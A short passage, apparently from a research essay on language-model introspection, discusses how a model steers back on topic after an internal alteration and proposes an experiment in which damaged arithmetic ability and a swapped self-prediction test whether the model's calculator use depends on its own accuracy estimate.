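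The model could have detected the problem from its own off-topic text, which an outsider could also do. Controls suggest that the recent on-topic words do not fully explain how it then stays on topic, so some internal process probably contributes. But the recovery does not depend on a self-report, and the model cannot distinguish a harmful alteration from a helpful one. The recovery is more like a controller steering a limping robot back onto its path than a robot working out which leg is short.

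A more direct test could give a model the choice between answering sums itself and using a calculator. Researchers would damage its ability to do long sums and, without mentioning the damage in the prompt, ask it to predict its accuracy. If the model detects the damage and acts on its prediction, it should start using the calculator for long sums but not for short ones. The researchers would then replace the new prediction with the one from before the damage. If the model went back to answering long sums itself, and got them wrong, its choice must have depended on the prediction.
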